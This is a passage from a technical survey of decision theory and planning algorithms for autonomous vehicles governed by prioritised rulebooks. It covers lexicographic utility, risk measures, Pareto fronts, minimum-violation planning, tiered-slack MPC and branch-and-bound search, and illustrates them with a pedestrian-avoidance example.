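Strict priorities require giving up continuity. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility, and the mathematicians Hausner and Thrall developed it in 1954. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list of utilities so that lotteries are ranked by comparing their lists of expected utilities lexicographically. With finitely many outcomes,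 a finite list is enough. If continuity also holds, the list needs only one entry.

Shakerinava and colleagues add the Safety First axiom, which reduces the list to two entries. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. The planner therefore compares plans by their probability of staying safe, and uses expected reward only to break ties. If a collision is the unsafe outcome, the planner rejects holding speed and gentle braking, which have collision probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, because the other two plans have no chance of a collision. It would still reject them if their collision probabilities were a million times smaller.

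Giving strict priority to avoiding collisions is even more rigid here than when outcomes are known, because every plan on a real road carries some risk of a collision and two estimated probabilities almost never tie. A plan with a 1.0001 in ten million chance of a collision would be rejected in favour of one with a 1.0000 in ten million chance, however late the vehicle would arrive under the second plan.

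The lexicographic approach keeps much of the structure that makes scalar rewards convenient. If past events don't affect preferences about the future, each step can have its own list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies in this setting keep many useful properties of optimal policies for scalar rewards, whereas policies under constraints on averages don't.

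### Dropping completeness

Hausner's theorem still assumes that people can compare every pair of lotteries. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that this assumption, called completeness, is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, without completeness, preferences that satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

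For example, suppose engineers agree only that one unit of collision score is between 3 and 10 times as bad as a metre of lane deviation. Holding speed has an expected collision score of 0.001 × 225 = 0.225, and swerving deviates by 1 m for certain. At a ratio of 3, holding speed is as bad as 0.675 m of deviation, so it is better than swerving. At a ratio of 10, it is as bad as 2.25 m, so swerving is better. The plans are therefore incomparable. If the engineers narrow the range to between 5 and 10, swerving is better at every ratio in that range.

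*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), which extends these theorems, notes that a decision maker may be several agents, each with a utility function. One example is a safety board whose members disagree about how much of one objective to give up for another. The board can approve the comparisons on which all its members agree and leave the rest open.

### Averaging before or after applying the cost function

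When several violations are uncertain, a planner with a cost function can either average each violation and then calculate the cost of the averages, or calculate the cost of each outcome and then average the costs. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the first method gives the "scalarised expected return" and the second gives the "expected scalarised return".

Suppose one plan is certain to violate two rules by (4, 4), and another has an equal chance of violating them by (0, 6) or (6, 0). The penalty for an outcome is its larger violation.

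| Method | Certain plan | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 4 | 3, the cost of (3, 3) | gamble |
| Cost first | 4 | 6, the cost of either result | certain plan |

If the cost function is a weighted sum, averaging the outcomes and then computing the cost always gives the same result as averaging their costs. With other cost functions, averaging the outcomes first can violate independence. Here (0, 6) and (6, 0) both have a cost of 6, so a coin flip between them should also have a cost of 6, but averaging first gives (3, 3), which has a cost of 3.

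A planner can average a plan's possible outcomes and then score the average, or score each outcome and then average the scores. As with coin flips between Pareto-optimal plans, the choice depends on whether people care about the average or about each trip. Averaging first suits a ferry company's yearly fuel use and delays, while scoring first suits injuries to passengers.

The same gamble is also a problem for incomplete preferences. Under the product order, neither of its possible outcomes, (0, 6) and (6, 0), is better than the certain plan's outcome, (4, 4). But if the acceptable cost functions are all the weighted sums whose weights add up to 1, the gamble is better under every one of them, because its expected cost is always 3 and the certain plan's cost is always 4.

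*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* argues against such preferences. It proposes that one lottery can be strictly better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is strictly better than at least one of the other's. This condition is uncontroversial when preferences are complete. The paper proves that, when preferences are incomplete, the condition conflicts with independence under some further plausible assumptions, and it develops a theory that gives up independence. An engineer who keeps independence must either accept some gambles of this kind or choose a set of cost functions that disagree about them. Adding the larger-violation cost to the set would be enough here, because that cost favours the certain plan and so makes the two plans incomparable.

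### A risk score for each rule

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebook avoids a common cost function by scoring the risk for each rule separately. Every rule r gets a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and the score of a plan is

r_risk(plan) = max(0, ρ(violation of r under the plan) − γ).

The risk measure can be the mean, the worst case, the value at risk or the conditional value at risk. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number that the violation stays at or below with a probability of at least α. The conditional value at risk is the mean violation over the worst 1 − α of cases. Different rules can use different measures, such as the conditional value at risk for collisions and the mean for discomfort.

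Each risk score is a non-negative number attached to a plan, so it is itself a rule. The result is therefore again a pre-order, for the same reason as with fixed thresholds on known violations. Engineers can also start from a regulator's rulebook for judging finished drives and add risk measures to it. In her later paper on optimal control, Wongpiromsarn extends the method from single trajectories to policies that react to events, and includes sensing and prediction errors in the uncertainty.

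If every rule uses the mean and a threshold of 0, the order also satisfies independence. Other choices, such as using the worst case, can violate it. Gentle braking has a worst-case collision score of 175, compared with 225 for holding speed. But if each is mixed in equal parts with a third plan that always scores 225, both mixtures have a worst case of 225.

### How the risk measure changes the choice

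The risk measure can reverse the ranking of holding speed and gentle braking on the collision rule.

| Plan | Mean | Worst case | Mean of the worst 1% | Mean of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.225 | 225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Brake gently | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with holding speed, gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely, because it encourages some pedestrians to cross, but it lowers the impact speed from 15 to 13.2 m/s. Holding speed is better on average, but gentle braking has the better worst case. Ranking the plans by conditional value at risk also puts holding speed first, unless the measure covers less than about the worst 0.13% of cases.

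A planner that minimises expected harm from collisions would choose gentle braking only if a collision at 15 m/s were more than ten times as bad as one at 13.2 m/s. If harm is measured by squared speed, the faster collision is only 1.29 times as bad. The worst-case ranking is therefore hard to defend in this example, because it ignores a tenfold increase in the chance of hitting someone.

The reversal affects the car's choice only if hard braking and swerving are unavailable or the rule has a threshold above 0. With a threshold of 0, the mean and the worst case both put those two plans ahead. For each plan, the next table gives one set of choices that makes it best, with thresholds of 0 for traffic flow and comfort.

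| Collision risk measure | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk at level 0.999 | 0 | below 1 m | hold speed |
| Mean or worst case | 0 | below 1 m | brake hard |
| Mean or worst case | 0 | 1 m or more | swerve |
| Worst case | at least 175 but below 225 | below 1 m | brake gently |

The first row allows a collision probability of up to 0.001, which equals the risk of holding speed. Since that plan violates no other rule, it ranks first. A fleet that accepted this risk would hit someone about once in every thousand such encounters. The value at risk would be the same whether the impact was gentle or fatal.

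Gentle braking needs the oddest specification. Hard braking and swerving have no collision risk, so gentle braking can compete only if its own risk is within the threshold. With the worst-case measure, this means treating a collision with a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s, or 48 km/h, as acceptable. (Wongpiromsarn doesn't list the lane threshold among the conditions for this result, but it is necessary. If a deviation of 1 m is allowed, swerving violates nothing and beats gentle braking.)

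All four rows use the same rules and priorities, so a regulator who publishes only these and leaves the risk measures and thresholds to manufacturers has not decided what the car should do.

The example also leaves out traffic in the other lane. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. A fuller model would include the risk that swerving also causes a collision.

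### Defending a plan after an accident

Wongpiromsarn calls a plan safe if its risk is within the threshold for every rule, including rules about comfort. She proves that if any safe plan exists, the optimal plans are exactly the safe ones. High thresholds can therefore leave many plans tied for best.

According to the earlier result about critics, a plan with less risk on one rule must do worse on some rule that isn't less important. When outcomes are uncertain, this disadvantage must occur in scenarios with a positive probability. For example, holding speed slows traffic less than gentle braking does, but it leads to a faster collision if a pedestrian steps out.

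After an accident, a critic is more likely to argue from what actually happened, by pointing to a plan that would have done better in that scenario. Wongpiromsarn proves that at least one of three replies is then available:

- The scenarios in which the other plan does better on that rule have a total probability of zero.
- The chosen plan's risk on that rule was within the threshold.
- In some other scenarios with a positive probability, the critic's plan does worse on that rule or on another rule that isn't less important.

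The third reply may be weak. The proposition doesn't require the other plan's disadvantage to be large or likely, only possible.

The proof also assumes that a risk measure always falls when the violation falls in some scenarios and rises in none. The mean has this property, but the worst case, the value at risk and the conditional value at risk don't. Suppose two policies act identically except when a pedestrian steps out at a certain distance. The first policy then crosses the lane line by 1 m and avoids a collision, while the second stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s. In another scenario, both hit someone at 15 m/s. Their worst-case collision scores tie at 225, so the planner compares them on the lane rule and picks the second policy.

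That choice contradicts the original rulebook, under which the first policy is better in one scenario and equal in all the others. All three replies require a collision threshold of at least 225. The contradiction cannot occur if all the rules use the mean with thresholds of 0. An engineer who wants the worst case to come first could keep the mean collision score as a rule directly below the worst-case rule, which would make the first policy better here.

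### Comparing the chances of reaching goals

Ranked temporal goals have no violation scores to average, so Rahmani and colleagues compare policies by their probabilities of reaching sets of good outcomes. They take three methods of comparison from the theory of stochastic orders.

In the garden example, the best outcome is pollinating tulips first and then another kind of flower. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids rank next, and these two outcomes are incomparable. Everything else ranks last. The weak order compares policies by their chance of getting an outcome at least as good as x, for each outcome x. The weak* order compares their chance of avoiding x and everything worse, again for each x. The strong order compares their chance of ending in each set of outcomes that includes everything better than any of its members. Under each order, one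 policy dominates another if none of its probabilities is lower and at least one is higher.

The choice of order can matter a great deal. The table adapts an example from Rahmani and colleagues to two garden policies, keeping the same structure.

| Set of outcomes | Policy P | Policy Q | Orders that use this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best outcome | 0 | 0.3 | weak, strong |
| the best, or two kinds starting with another flower | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
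| the best, or only tulips | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| anything but the worst | 0.8 | 0.5 | weak*, strong |

Q dominates P under the weak order because only Q can achieve the best outcome. P dominates Q under the weak* order because P fails less often, and the two plans are incomparable under the strong order. The weak order is a poor choice for a robot whose worst outcome is an injury, since it can rank a plan higher even when that plan is more likely to cause an injury.

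Under the strong order, one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that respects the ranking of outcomes. This is because any such function on a finite set of outcomes is a constant plus a sum of positive amounts, each added when the outcome is in one of the sets that the strong order uses.

To find a policy that no other policy dominates, the planner follows three steps:

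1. Combine the Markov decision process with the preference automaton, so that each state records both the robot's situation and its progress towards the goals.
2. For each set of outcomes in the chosen order, add the objective of maximising the probability of ending in that set.
3. Find a Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives.

The objectives are the same probabilities that the order compares, so a policy that is Pareto-optimal for them is non-dominated under the order.

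In the earlier version of the work, Rahmani and colleagues tested the weak order on a simulated bee robot with enough battery for 12 time steps. A bird could force it to hide, and rain could stop it from pollinating. They combined the objectives in a weighted sum with 100 random sets of weights and found 100 policies, none of which dominated another. One policy had a 24% chance of the best outcome and a 74% chance of pollinating only tulips. Another was practically certain to pollinate two kinds of flowers in the less preferred order. The owner's ranking doesn't determine which of these two policies is better.

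The weights settle that question, and they amount to a utility function. For the first policy, they were 0.50 on the best outcome, 0.17 and 0.21 on the two middle sets, and 0.12 on the set of all outcomes. Each outcome's utility is the sum of the weights of the sets that contain it, which gives 1.00 for the best outcome, 0.29 for two kinds in the less preferred order, 0.33 for only tulips and 0.12 for the worst. The planner maximises expected utility. A supporter of scalar utility can therefore say that every policy found this way comes from an ordinary expected-utility planner, although the owner never had to state the utilities.

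Stochastic orders can also fail to rank plans when some outcomes are rare but severe. In the pedestrian example, the rulebook ranks all possible results from best to worst, so the three orders coincide. They still rank only one of the six pairs of plans, placing hard braking above swerving. Holding speed has the highest chance of a perfect result but is also the only plan that can end in a collision at 15 m/s, and people with different attitudes to risk can disagree about whether that chance justifies the risk.

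### Violations that occur together

The main objection to scoring risk rule by rule is that it ignores whether violations happen together. Suppose one rule is to avoid hitting people and another is to keep the road clear for ambulances. Plan A has a 1% chance of breaking both rules together. Plan B has a 1% chance of breaking each rule, but never breaks both. If each rule's violations are equally severe under both plans, their distribution is also the same, so the plans tie on all four risk measures.

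Few people would regard plans A and B as equally good. In the 1% of drives where plan A leads to a violation, the car both injures someone and blocks the ambulance. But 99% of drives under plan A have no violation, compared with 98% under plan B, so someone who thinks the violations don't make each other worse may prefer A.

Separate thresholds have the same weakness. If each of 15 rules allows a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of breaking at least one can be from 0.1% to 1.5%, depending on how often the violations coincide.

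A rule can measure anything about a complete realisation, including a combination of harms. Engineers could therefore distinguish A from B by adding a rule that measures how long an injured person waits for an ambulance. They could also combine the violations of equally ranked rules within each realisation and apply the risk measure to the result. Taking the mean of a plain sum would not help, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means regardless of how often the violations occur together. They would have to penalise simultaneous violations by more than their sum, or use a risk measure that depends on the tail of the distribution.

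Both remedies work within the existing definitions, but the first requires engineers to anticipate which harms make each other worse, which means checking 105 pairs for a rulebook with 15 rules. The second requires exchange rates.

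## The cost of computing a plan under each approach

Finding all the non-dominated plans can take far more computation than finding one acceptable plan. A committee comparing trade-offs needs the full set but can wait for it, while a car about to reach a parked van needs one acceptable plan within a fraction of a second.

With scalar utility, a planner needs to find only one plan, while computing the Pareto front requires finding all the non-dominated plans or a good sample of them. With a rulebook, a planner can do either, and it can use a total refinement of the rulebook to find one acceptable plan.

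### How many Pareto-optimal plans there can be

In 1980 Pierre Hansen showed that the number of Pareto-optimal routes can grow exponentially with the size of a road network. This happens, for example, in a chain of junctions where two roads connect each junction to the next. In the first pair, taking one road violates rule 1 by 1, and taking the other violates rule 2 by 1. The size of these violations doubles with each subsequent pair.

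With three pairs of roads there are eight routes, and their total violations are (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on to (7, 0). Every route that does better on one rule does worse on the other, so all eight are Pareto-optimal. With 20 pairs there are 1,048,576 Pareto-optimal routes, and with 30 pairs there are more than a billion on a map with only 31 junctions.

Planning on this map is easy with the other approaches. A weighted sum is always lowest at one end of the list, so those two routes form a convex coverage set. A planner that ranks rule 1 above rule 2 always takes the road that avoids breaking rule 1.

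The chain requires violations of very different sizes. If all violations are whole numbers and no route's total exceeds 1,000 on any rule, there are at most 1,001 Pareto-optimal pairs of totals with two rules. This is because, for each total on rule 1, only the lowest total on rule 2 can be Pareto-optimal. With three rules the limit is about a million, and with 15 it is 1001¹⁴. For a driving specification, the number of rules is therefore likely to be a bigger computational problem than the size of the map.

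A rulebook never has more non-dominated plans than the Pareto front for the same rules, but it can have as many. If the two rules in the chain are incomparable, all the routes remain non-dominated. Adding a collision rule above them removes routes only if some have a higher collision score than others.

### Keeping the set small by approximation

A planner can shorten the list of Pareto-optimal plans by accepting plans that are nearly as good. In 2000, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that there is always a short list that includes, for every possible plan, one that comes within a chosen factor of it, such as 1.1, on every objective. For a fixed number of objectives, the length of this list grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

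With two rules, we can build the set by dividing the possible violations of rule 1 into bands, each with an upper limit 10% higher than the one before, plus a separate band for 0. In each band, we keep the plan that violates rule 2 least. Any other plan in the band violates rule 2 at least as much, and it violates rule 1 by at most 10% less. For the chain with 20 pairs of roads, 147 bands cover every violation from 0 to 1,048,575, so at most 147 plans can represent more than a million.

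Each further rule multiplies the limit by 147. With five rules it is about 467 million, so approximation solves the problem of large maps but not of long specifications. (These are upper limits, and many real problems need fewer plans.)

A search that drops near-duplicate plans as it goes needs a tighter tolerance at each step than it allows overall, because the errors multiply. If it accepts plans that are worse by a factor of 1.1 at each of 20 steps, the final plan can be 6.7 times as bad as the one it replaced. To stay within 10% overall, it can allow a factor of only about 1.0048 at each step.

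Approximation also affects strict priorities. The set always includes a collision-free plan if one exists, because 1.1 times zero is zero. But if every plan hits someone, the set may leave out the plan with the gentlest collision and keep one whose collision score is 10% higher. A planner that puts collisions first would reject that substitute, however much better it was on the other rules.

### Shortest paths with a list of costs

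If the violations add up along a route, a planner can find the best route under a lexicographic order with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path search. The only change needed is to store a list of scores at each junction instead of a single number.

1. Give the starting point a list of zeros.
2. Among the junctions not yet finished, pick the one with the lexicographically lowest list and mark it as finished.
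3. For each road that leaves it, add the road's scores to the list. Store the result at the other end if it beats the list already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal is finished.

When routes are compared rule by rule in order of priority, the search can keep only the best partial route to each junction, as it can with a single cost, because extending two routes in the same way doesn't change which is better. For example, if two routes tie on the first two rules and score 2 and 5 on the third, adding the same scores to both leaves the first two rules tied and the difference on the third unchanged.

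The search also relies on violations being non-negative, so that extending a route can never improve it. Once a junction has the lowest violation list of all the remaining junctions, no detour through another junction can give it a better list. Rule violations are non-negative by definition, but a cost function that gives bonuses for good behaviour may produce negative values.

Comparing two lists of 15 scores takes at most 15 steps, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. On the chain of junctions, the search stores one list at each junction instead of up to a million.

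Under an incomplete rulebook, extending two partial routes in the same way also leaves their order unchanged, because the order depends only on which route scores lower on each rule. A planner searching for all the non-dominated routes can therefore discard any partial route that is strictly worse than another to the same junction. It has to keep the incomparable ones, and their number can grow exponentially.

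### When the search discards the wrong route

The method can fail if a rule's score is the maximum along the route instead of the sum. Suppose the top rule measures the farthest the car strays into the next lane, and a lower rule measures delay. Two partial routes reach the same junction, and on the remaining road the car strays by at most 7 and is delayed by a further 2.

| Route | Scores at the junction | Scores at the goal |
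|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 10) | (7, 12) |
| B | (5, 1) | (7, 3) |

At the junction, A is better because 3 is less than 5, so the search discards B. But both routes later reach a maximum of 7, so they tie on the top rule, and B is then better because it has less delay.

This failure occurs only when another rule ranks below the maximum. If the maximum has the lowest priority or is the only rule, a later tie can't reverse an earlier ranking, so the search still finds a best route.

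Sequential lexicographic optimisation avoids the problem by handling one rule at a time. In the example, the planner first finds the lowest maximum score of any route to the goal, which is 7. It then deletes every stretch of road with a score above 7 and searches the rest for the route with the least delay, which is B. For an additive rule, it keeps only the stretches that lie on a route with the lowest total. With 15 rules, it needs at most 15 searches, even if some rules use sums and others use maximums.

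Many natural driving rules are not additive.

| Violation measure | What happens when the route gets longer |
|---|---|
| travel time, length or energy used | scores add up |
| time above the speed limit or outside the lane | scores add up |
| number of lane changes | scores add up |
| furthest distance into the next lane | the larger score counts |
| largest shortfall in clearance | the larger score counts |
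| time above the limit multiplied by the largest excess | the planner must remember both numbers |
| minutes late | the planner must remember the total time |

An engineer can replace a maximum with a sum or an integral, but this changes the rule. Driving 10 cm too close to a row of parked cars for a minute may then score worse than nearly touching one of them for a second.

### Why risk measures cause the same problem

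Under most risk measures, a planner also cannot safely discard partial routes. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the remaining road adds a violation of 5 in rain and none when it is dry.

| Route | Rain | Dry | Worst case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the junction | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, at the junction | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| A, at the goal | 11 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| B, at the goal | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

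A planner that minimises the worst case prefers A at the junction but B at the goal. The conditional value at risk over the worst half of cases gives the same numbers here, as does the value at risk at any level above 0.5. A planner that minimises the mean prefers A at both points, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

Even the mean stops working if the rule has a threshold above 0, because two partial routes can both be within the threshold at the junction, and the rest of the road may take only one of them over it.

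A planner could store a separate score for every scenario, but it could then discard very few partial routes, because one route is rarely at least as good as another in every scenario. Planners that use these risk measures usually have to evaluate complete plans instead.

### Minimum-violation planning

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the drive. If a car must signal before changing lanes, for example, the planner has to track whether it has signalled. Minimum-violation planning does this by combining a road graph with a rule automaton, a finite automaton that records the history relevant to the rules. Each node of the combined graph, called the product, pairs a place with an automaton state. The planner adds the penalty for any rule violation to each edge and searches for the shortest path.

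The product can be very large. If a graph has 1,000 places and one rule needs an automaton with two states, the product has 2,000 nodes. With ten such rules, it can have 1,024,000 nodes.

*Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) avoids building the product by restricting the rules. Each rule must require a condition to hold at every moment, and the condition can refer only to the present and the next moment. The program can then calculate the violation on each connection from the facts at its two ends and along the way, so it doesn't need an automaton. The paper reports that this form can express all the rules enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for self-driving cars. A rule that depends on more of the past, such as waiting three seconds at a stop sign, needs extra information in the state.

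Being in a bad state and making a bad move are penalised differently. Driving outside the lane adds a penalty equal to the time spent there, while a forbidden change from one state to another adds a penalty of 1. An engineer can therefore minimise the number of lane changes as well as the time in the wrong lane.

For n sampled positions and an automaton with K states, the earlier algorithm's running time grows as K² × n log n. The new algorithm's running time grows as n log n, the same as ordinary sampling-based motion planning. With ten two-state rules, K can be up to 1,024 and K² up to about a million. These are growth rates, and the actual speed-up depends on the program and the scene.

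Wongpiromsarn and colleagues tested a planner that picks random positions, connects nearby ones with curves the car can drive, and scores each connection. In the test, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranked first, staying on the road second, clearance and lane keeping third with equal weights, and travel time last. After 800 sampled positions, a version that kept only the best connection into each position had scores of (0, 0, 12.7, 37.0). A version that kept all the connections had lower scores of (0, 0, 11.9, 35.5). Both quickly found plans that met the top two rules.

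Most of the computing time went into checking where the car's outline overlapped lanes and obstacles, not into comparing the lists of scores. Ordinary motion planners also spend most of their time on collision checks.

As the number of samples grows, the planner's result converges to the best possible plan with probability 1, provided the rules refer only to the present moment. This guarantee does not hold for rules about the next moment or for some other violation measures. The planner still returns the best route in the graph it has built, but that graph may contain no good routes.

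The method treats the surroundings as predictable and relies on frequent replanning. If a parked vehicle starts to move while the car is overtaking it, the best plan can become the worst. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that a similar situation led to a collision between Cornell's and MIT's cars in the 2007 race. To save time after such a change, their planner keeps its graph and updates the scores. This works better if the planner has kept all the graph's connections.

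### Relaxing rules in order of priority

Some planners choose a car's steering and acceleration directly, because a car doesn't move between fixed points on a graph. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues developed an early way to do this with ranked rules. Their program first tries to obey every rule. If it can't, it relaxes classes of rules in order of priority until it finds a trajectory.

With three classes of rules, numbered from 1 (least important) to 3 (most important), the planner first tries to keep every rule. It then tries relaxing class 1, class 2, classes 1 and 2 together, class 3, and so on. It therefore breaks a class 3 rule only after trying every combination that keeps class 3 intact.

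During each attempt, the program divides the drive into short intervals and solves an optimisation problem for each one. The constraints keep the car in states that comply with the rules, and another term steers it towards the middle of its lane. With the current state fixed, each problem is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve quickly. Each one usually took less than 0.01 seconds to solve in Matlab.

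The number of attempts can be a problem because N classes have 2ᴺ combinations. Censi and colleagues expected a full rulebook to have about a dozen priority groups, which would give 4,096 combinations. If a trajectory had 50 intervals and each took 0.01 seconds to compute, trying every combination in sequence would take about 34 minutes. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the program on several processors.

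A simpler search would usually be enough. The program could start with the most important class and ask whether it can satisfy that class while relaxing all the others. It would then add the next class, keep it if the problem still had a solution and relax it otherwise. This takes only 12 attempts for 12 classes and finds the same combination, as long as relaxing more rules never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. (A controller that decides one interval at a time may not meet this condition, because a different choice now can lead it into trouble later.)

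Deciding one interval at a time can also make the plan worse, because the car may obey every rule now and later have to break an important one, when a small early violation would have prevented this. When several classes are relaxed, the program minimises a weighted sum of their squared violations and the control effort, so the weights again set exchange rates between them.

The constraints need smooth formulas, but the distance between two rectangular vehicles doesn't have one, and calculating it involves up to 64 combinations of corners and edges. Xiao and colleagues instead cover each rectangle with equal discs and keep the discs apart. For a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, three discs need a radius of 1.25 m, so the program treats the car as up to 25 cm wider on each side. Using more discs fits the car more closely but adds constraints. On a narrow road, the extra width could make the program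 relax a rule that the real car could have obeyed.

### Predictive control with tiered slacks

Model predictive control plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new position. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to handle nine families of driving rules in one optimisation problem, planning 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds.

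Sequential optimisation runs thousands of times a second for some problems in controlling robot bodies. An argument against using it for a car is that every cycle would require several difficult nonlinear optimisations, and holding each result fixed would make it harder to reuse the previous solution as a starting point.

Their controller instead sorts the rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. At each time step, each tier has one slack, a non-negative number that sets how far its rules may fall short. The controller multiplies the squared slacks by 10⁸, 10⁵, 100 and 1, respectively, and adds them. Limits on acceleration, steering and speed have no slack, so the optimiser can't relax them to satisfy other rules.

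Hajieghrary and colleagues describe this as a bias towards important rules rather than a strict priority. Going 1 mm past the road-edge margin adds a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.001² = 100, the same as braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfort limit. Because the penalty grows with the square of the slack, the first fraction of a millimetre is barely penalised. With a large enough weight, penalising the slack itself would enforce the safety constraints exactly whenever possible, but the researchers found that squaring it made their solver more reliable.

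Sharing a slack also creates exchange rates between violations in the same tier. The controller measures road-edge violations in metres and collision risk in square metres, as the required distance squared minus the actual distance squared. With a required distance of 3 m, coming 10 cm too close gives 9 − 8.41 = 0.59, which counts the same as going 59 cm past the road-edge margin. As an improvement, the authors propose dividing each violation by a suitable threshold to put them on a common scale.

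The controller was tested on 150 scenes from recorded traffic, simulated on a workstation. The optimisation problem had 304 variables and 818 constraints, and each constraint involved only a few variables. The table gives the solving times with and without a 90-millisecond limit on processor time.

| Measure | No time limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28.4 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Mean | 77.6 ms | 39.6 ms |
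| 99th percentile | 1.08 s | 96 ms |
| Maximum | 5.74 s | 104 ms |

Without a limit, the controller usually finished within its 100 ms cycle, but the slowest solution took more than 57 times that long. The slow cases were concentrated in the hardest scenes, where a late plan matters most. In 0.58% of the 28,131 cycles, the solver failed and the car braked gently instead.

With the limit, 11.9% of the solutions stopped early, and these may describe impossible movements. In a separate run of 50 scenes, the next position in these solutions was usually within 1 mm of where the controls would take the car, but the largest error was 15.5 m. The controller therefore simulates the chosen controls before moving the car, so the next position is physically possible. The rest of the plan may still break rules that a finished solution would have satisfied.

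The order of the tiers affected compliance. With the tiers in order, the controller complied with 16 safety and traffic-law rules almost as often as the recorded human drivers, averaging 0.04 percentage points lower. The gap was 0.91 points when all four weights were 10⁴ and 1.03 points when they were all 10⁸, so making every rule stricter didn't help.

That average includes drops in compliance of 2.9 points for staying off surfaces that cars can't drive on, 2.3 for the speed limit and 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crossings, had no term in the optimisation problem. The simulation gave the controller the exact positions of other vehicles, and the timings come from a workstation processor, not a car's computer.

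### Branch and bound for risk scores

Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 algorithm keeps the priorities separate and works with risk measures that have no simple formula. It estimates the risk of each complete plan by simulation, so the rules can use maximums over time.

A few numbers describe each policy, such as the points that shape a car's path. The set of all possible values forms a box, and the algorithm divides it into smaller boxes. It assumes that the risk is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, which means that the risks of two policies a distance D apart differ by at most L × D.

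Suppose a policy has two parameters, a box is 1 unit wide in each direction, and L is 2, so the risk changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The simulation gives a risk of 5 at the centre. No policy in the box is more than 0.71 from the centre, so the risk is at least 5 − 2 × 0.71 = 3.58 throughout. If the algorithm has already found a policy with a risk of 3, it can discard the whole box without further tests. Otherwise, it may split the box in two and test the centre of each half. This method is called branch and bound.

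Once the rulebook is a total order, the algorithm does the following for each rule in turn:

1. Find a good policy among those left by the more important rules, and use its risk as an upper limit.
2. Discard every box whose lowest possible risk is above that limit. If the policy meets the rule's threshold, use the threshold as the limit.
3. Split the widest box that is still uncertain, test the new policies and repeat until time runs out or no uncertain boxes remain.
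4. Pass the remaining boxes and policies to the next rule.

A standard branch-and-bound algorithm only has to find one best policy, so it often splits the most promising box of policies first. To find one plan under a priority order, the algorithm must find all the policies that might still be best at every level except the last, because it uses the lower-priority rules to choose among them.

Wongpiromsarn compared splitting the widest box with splitting the most promising box on a test problem with two parameters and one rule. After 900 splits, both methods gave the same guarantee on the best policy's risk when they used the threshold in their bounds. But splitting the widest box ruled out the unsuitable part of the space much faster. A search over a 30 × 30 grid found a policy of similar quality but gave no guarantee.

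### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm can stop at any time and return a policy, along with a gap for each rule. Each gap is an upper bound on how much the policy's excess risk exceeds the lowest excess risk among the policies that remain after applying the higher rules.

A small gap on an important rule can change which policy is chosen. Suppose policy A has an excess risk of 0 on the first rule and 10 on the second, while policy B has 0.1 and 0. If the algorithm runs out of time on the first rule before testing A, it keeps every policy with an excess risk of up to 0.1 on that rule, then selects B using the second. The reported gaps can be 0.1 and 0, but A would have been selected under strict priority.

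(The paper says that the sets it keeps always contain the exact solution. This is true for the top rule, but the example shows that it can fail further down. The second rule discards A, which is the exact solution. The guarantee about the gaps doesn't depend on that claim.)

Thresholds reduce this problem. If the algorithm finds a policy within the threshold for the top rule, that policy's excess risk is 0 and so is the gap. The algorithm then uses the remaining rules to choose only among policies that meet the threshold.

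The gaps shrink to zero with enough time if the algorithm tests suitable policies and the allowed policies exactly fill a finite set of boxes. Physical limits on a car's speed and steering can give the set of allowed policies a more complicated shape, so the second condition may fail.

### How the cost grows with dimension

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the earlier example, which had two parameters, the farthest point in the box was 0.71 from its centre. With eight parameters and the same box width, that distance is 1.41, so the lowest possible risk in the box falls from 3.59 to 2.17. The algorithm can then no longer discard the box if the best policy it has found has a risk of 3.

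Halving the box in all eight directions would restore the old precision, but takes 255 splits and produces 256 boxes. Wongpiromsarn's convergence proof also limits the number of boxes with a side longer than an eighth of the original. For a search that starts from one box, the limit is 127 with two parameters and about 33.6 million with eight. Discarding boxes early can keep the actual number far lower.

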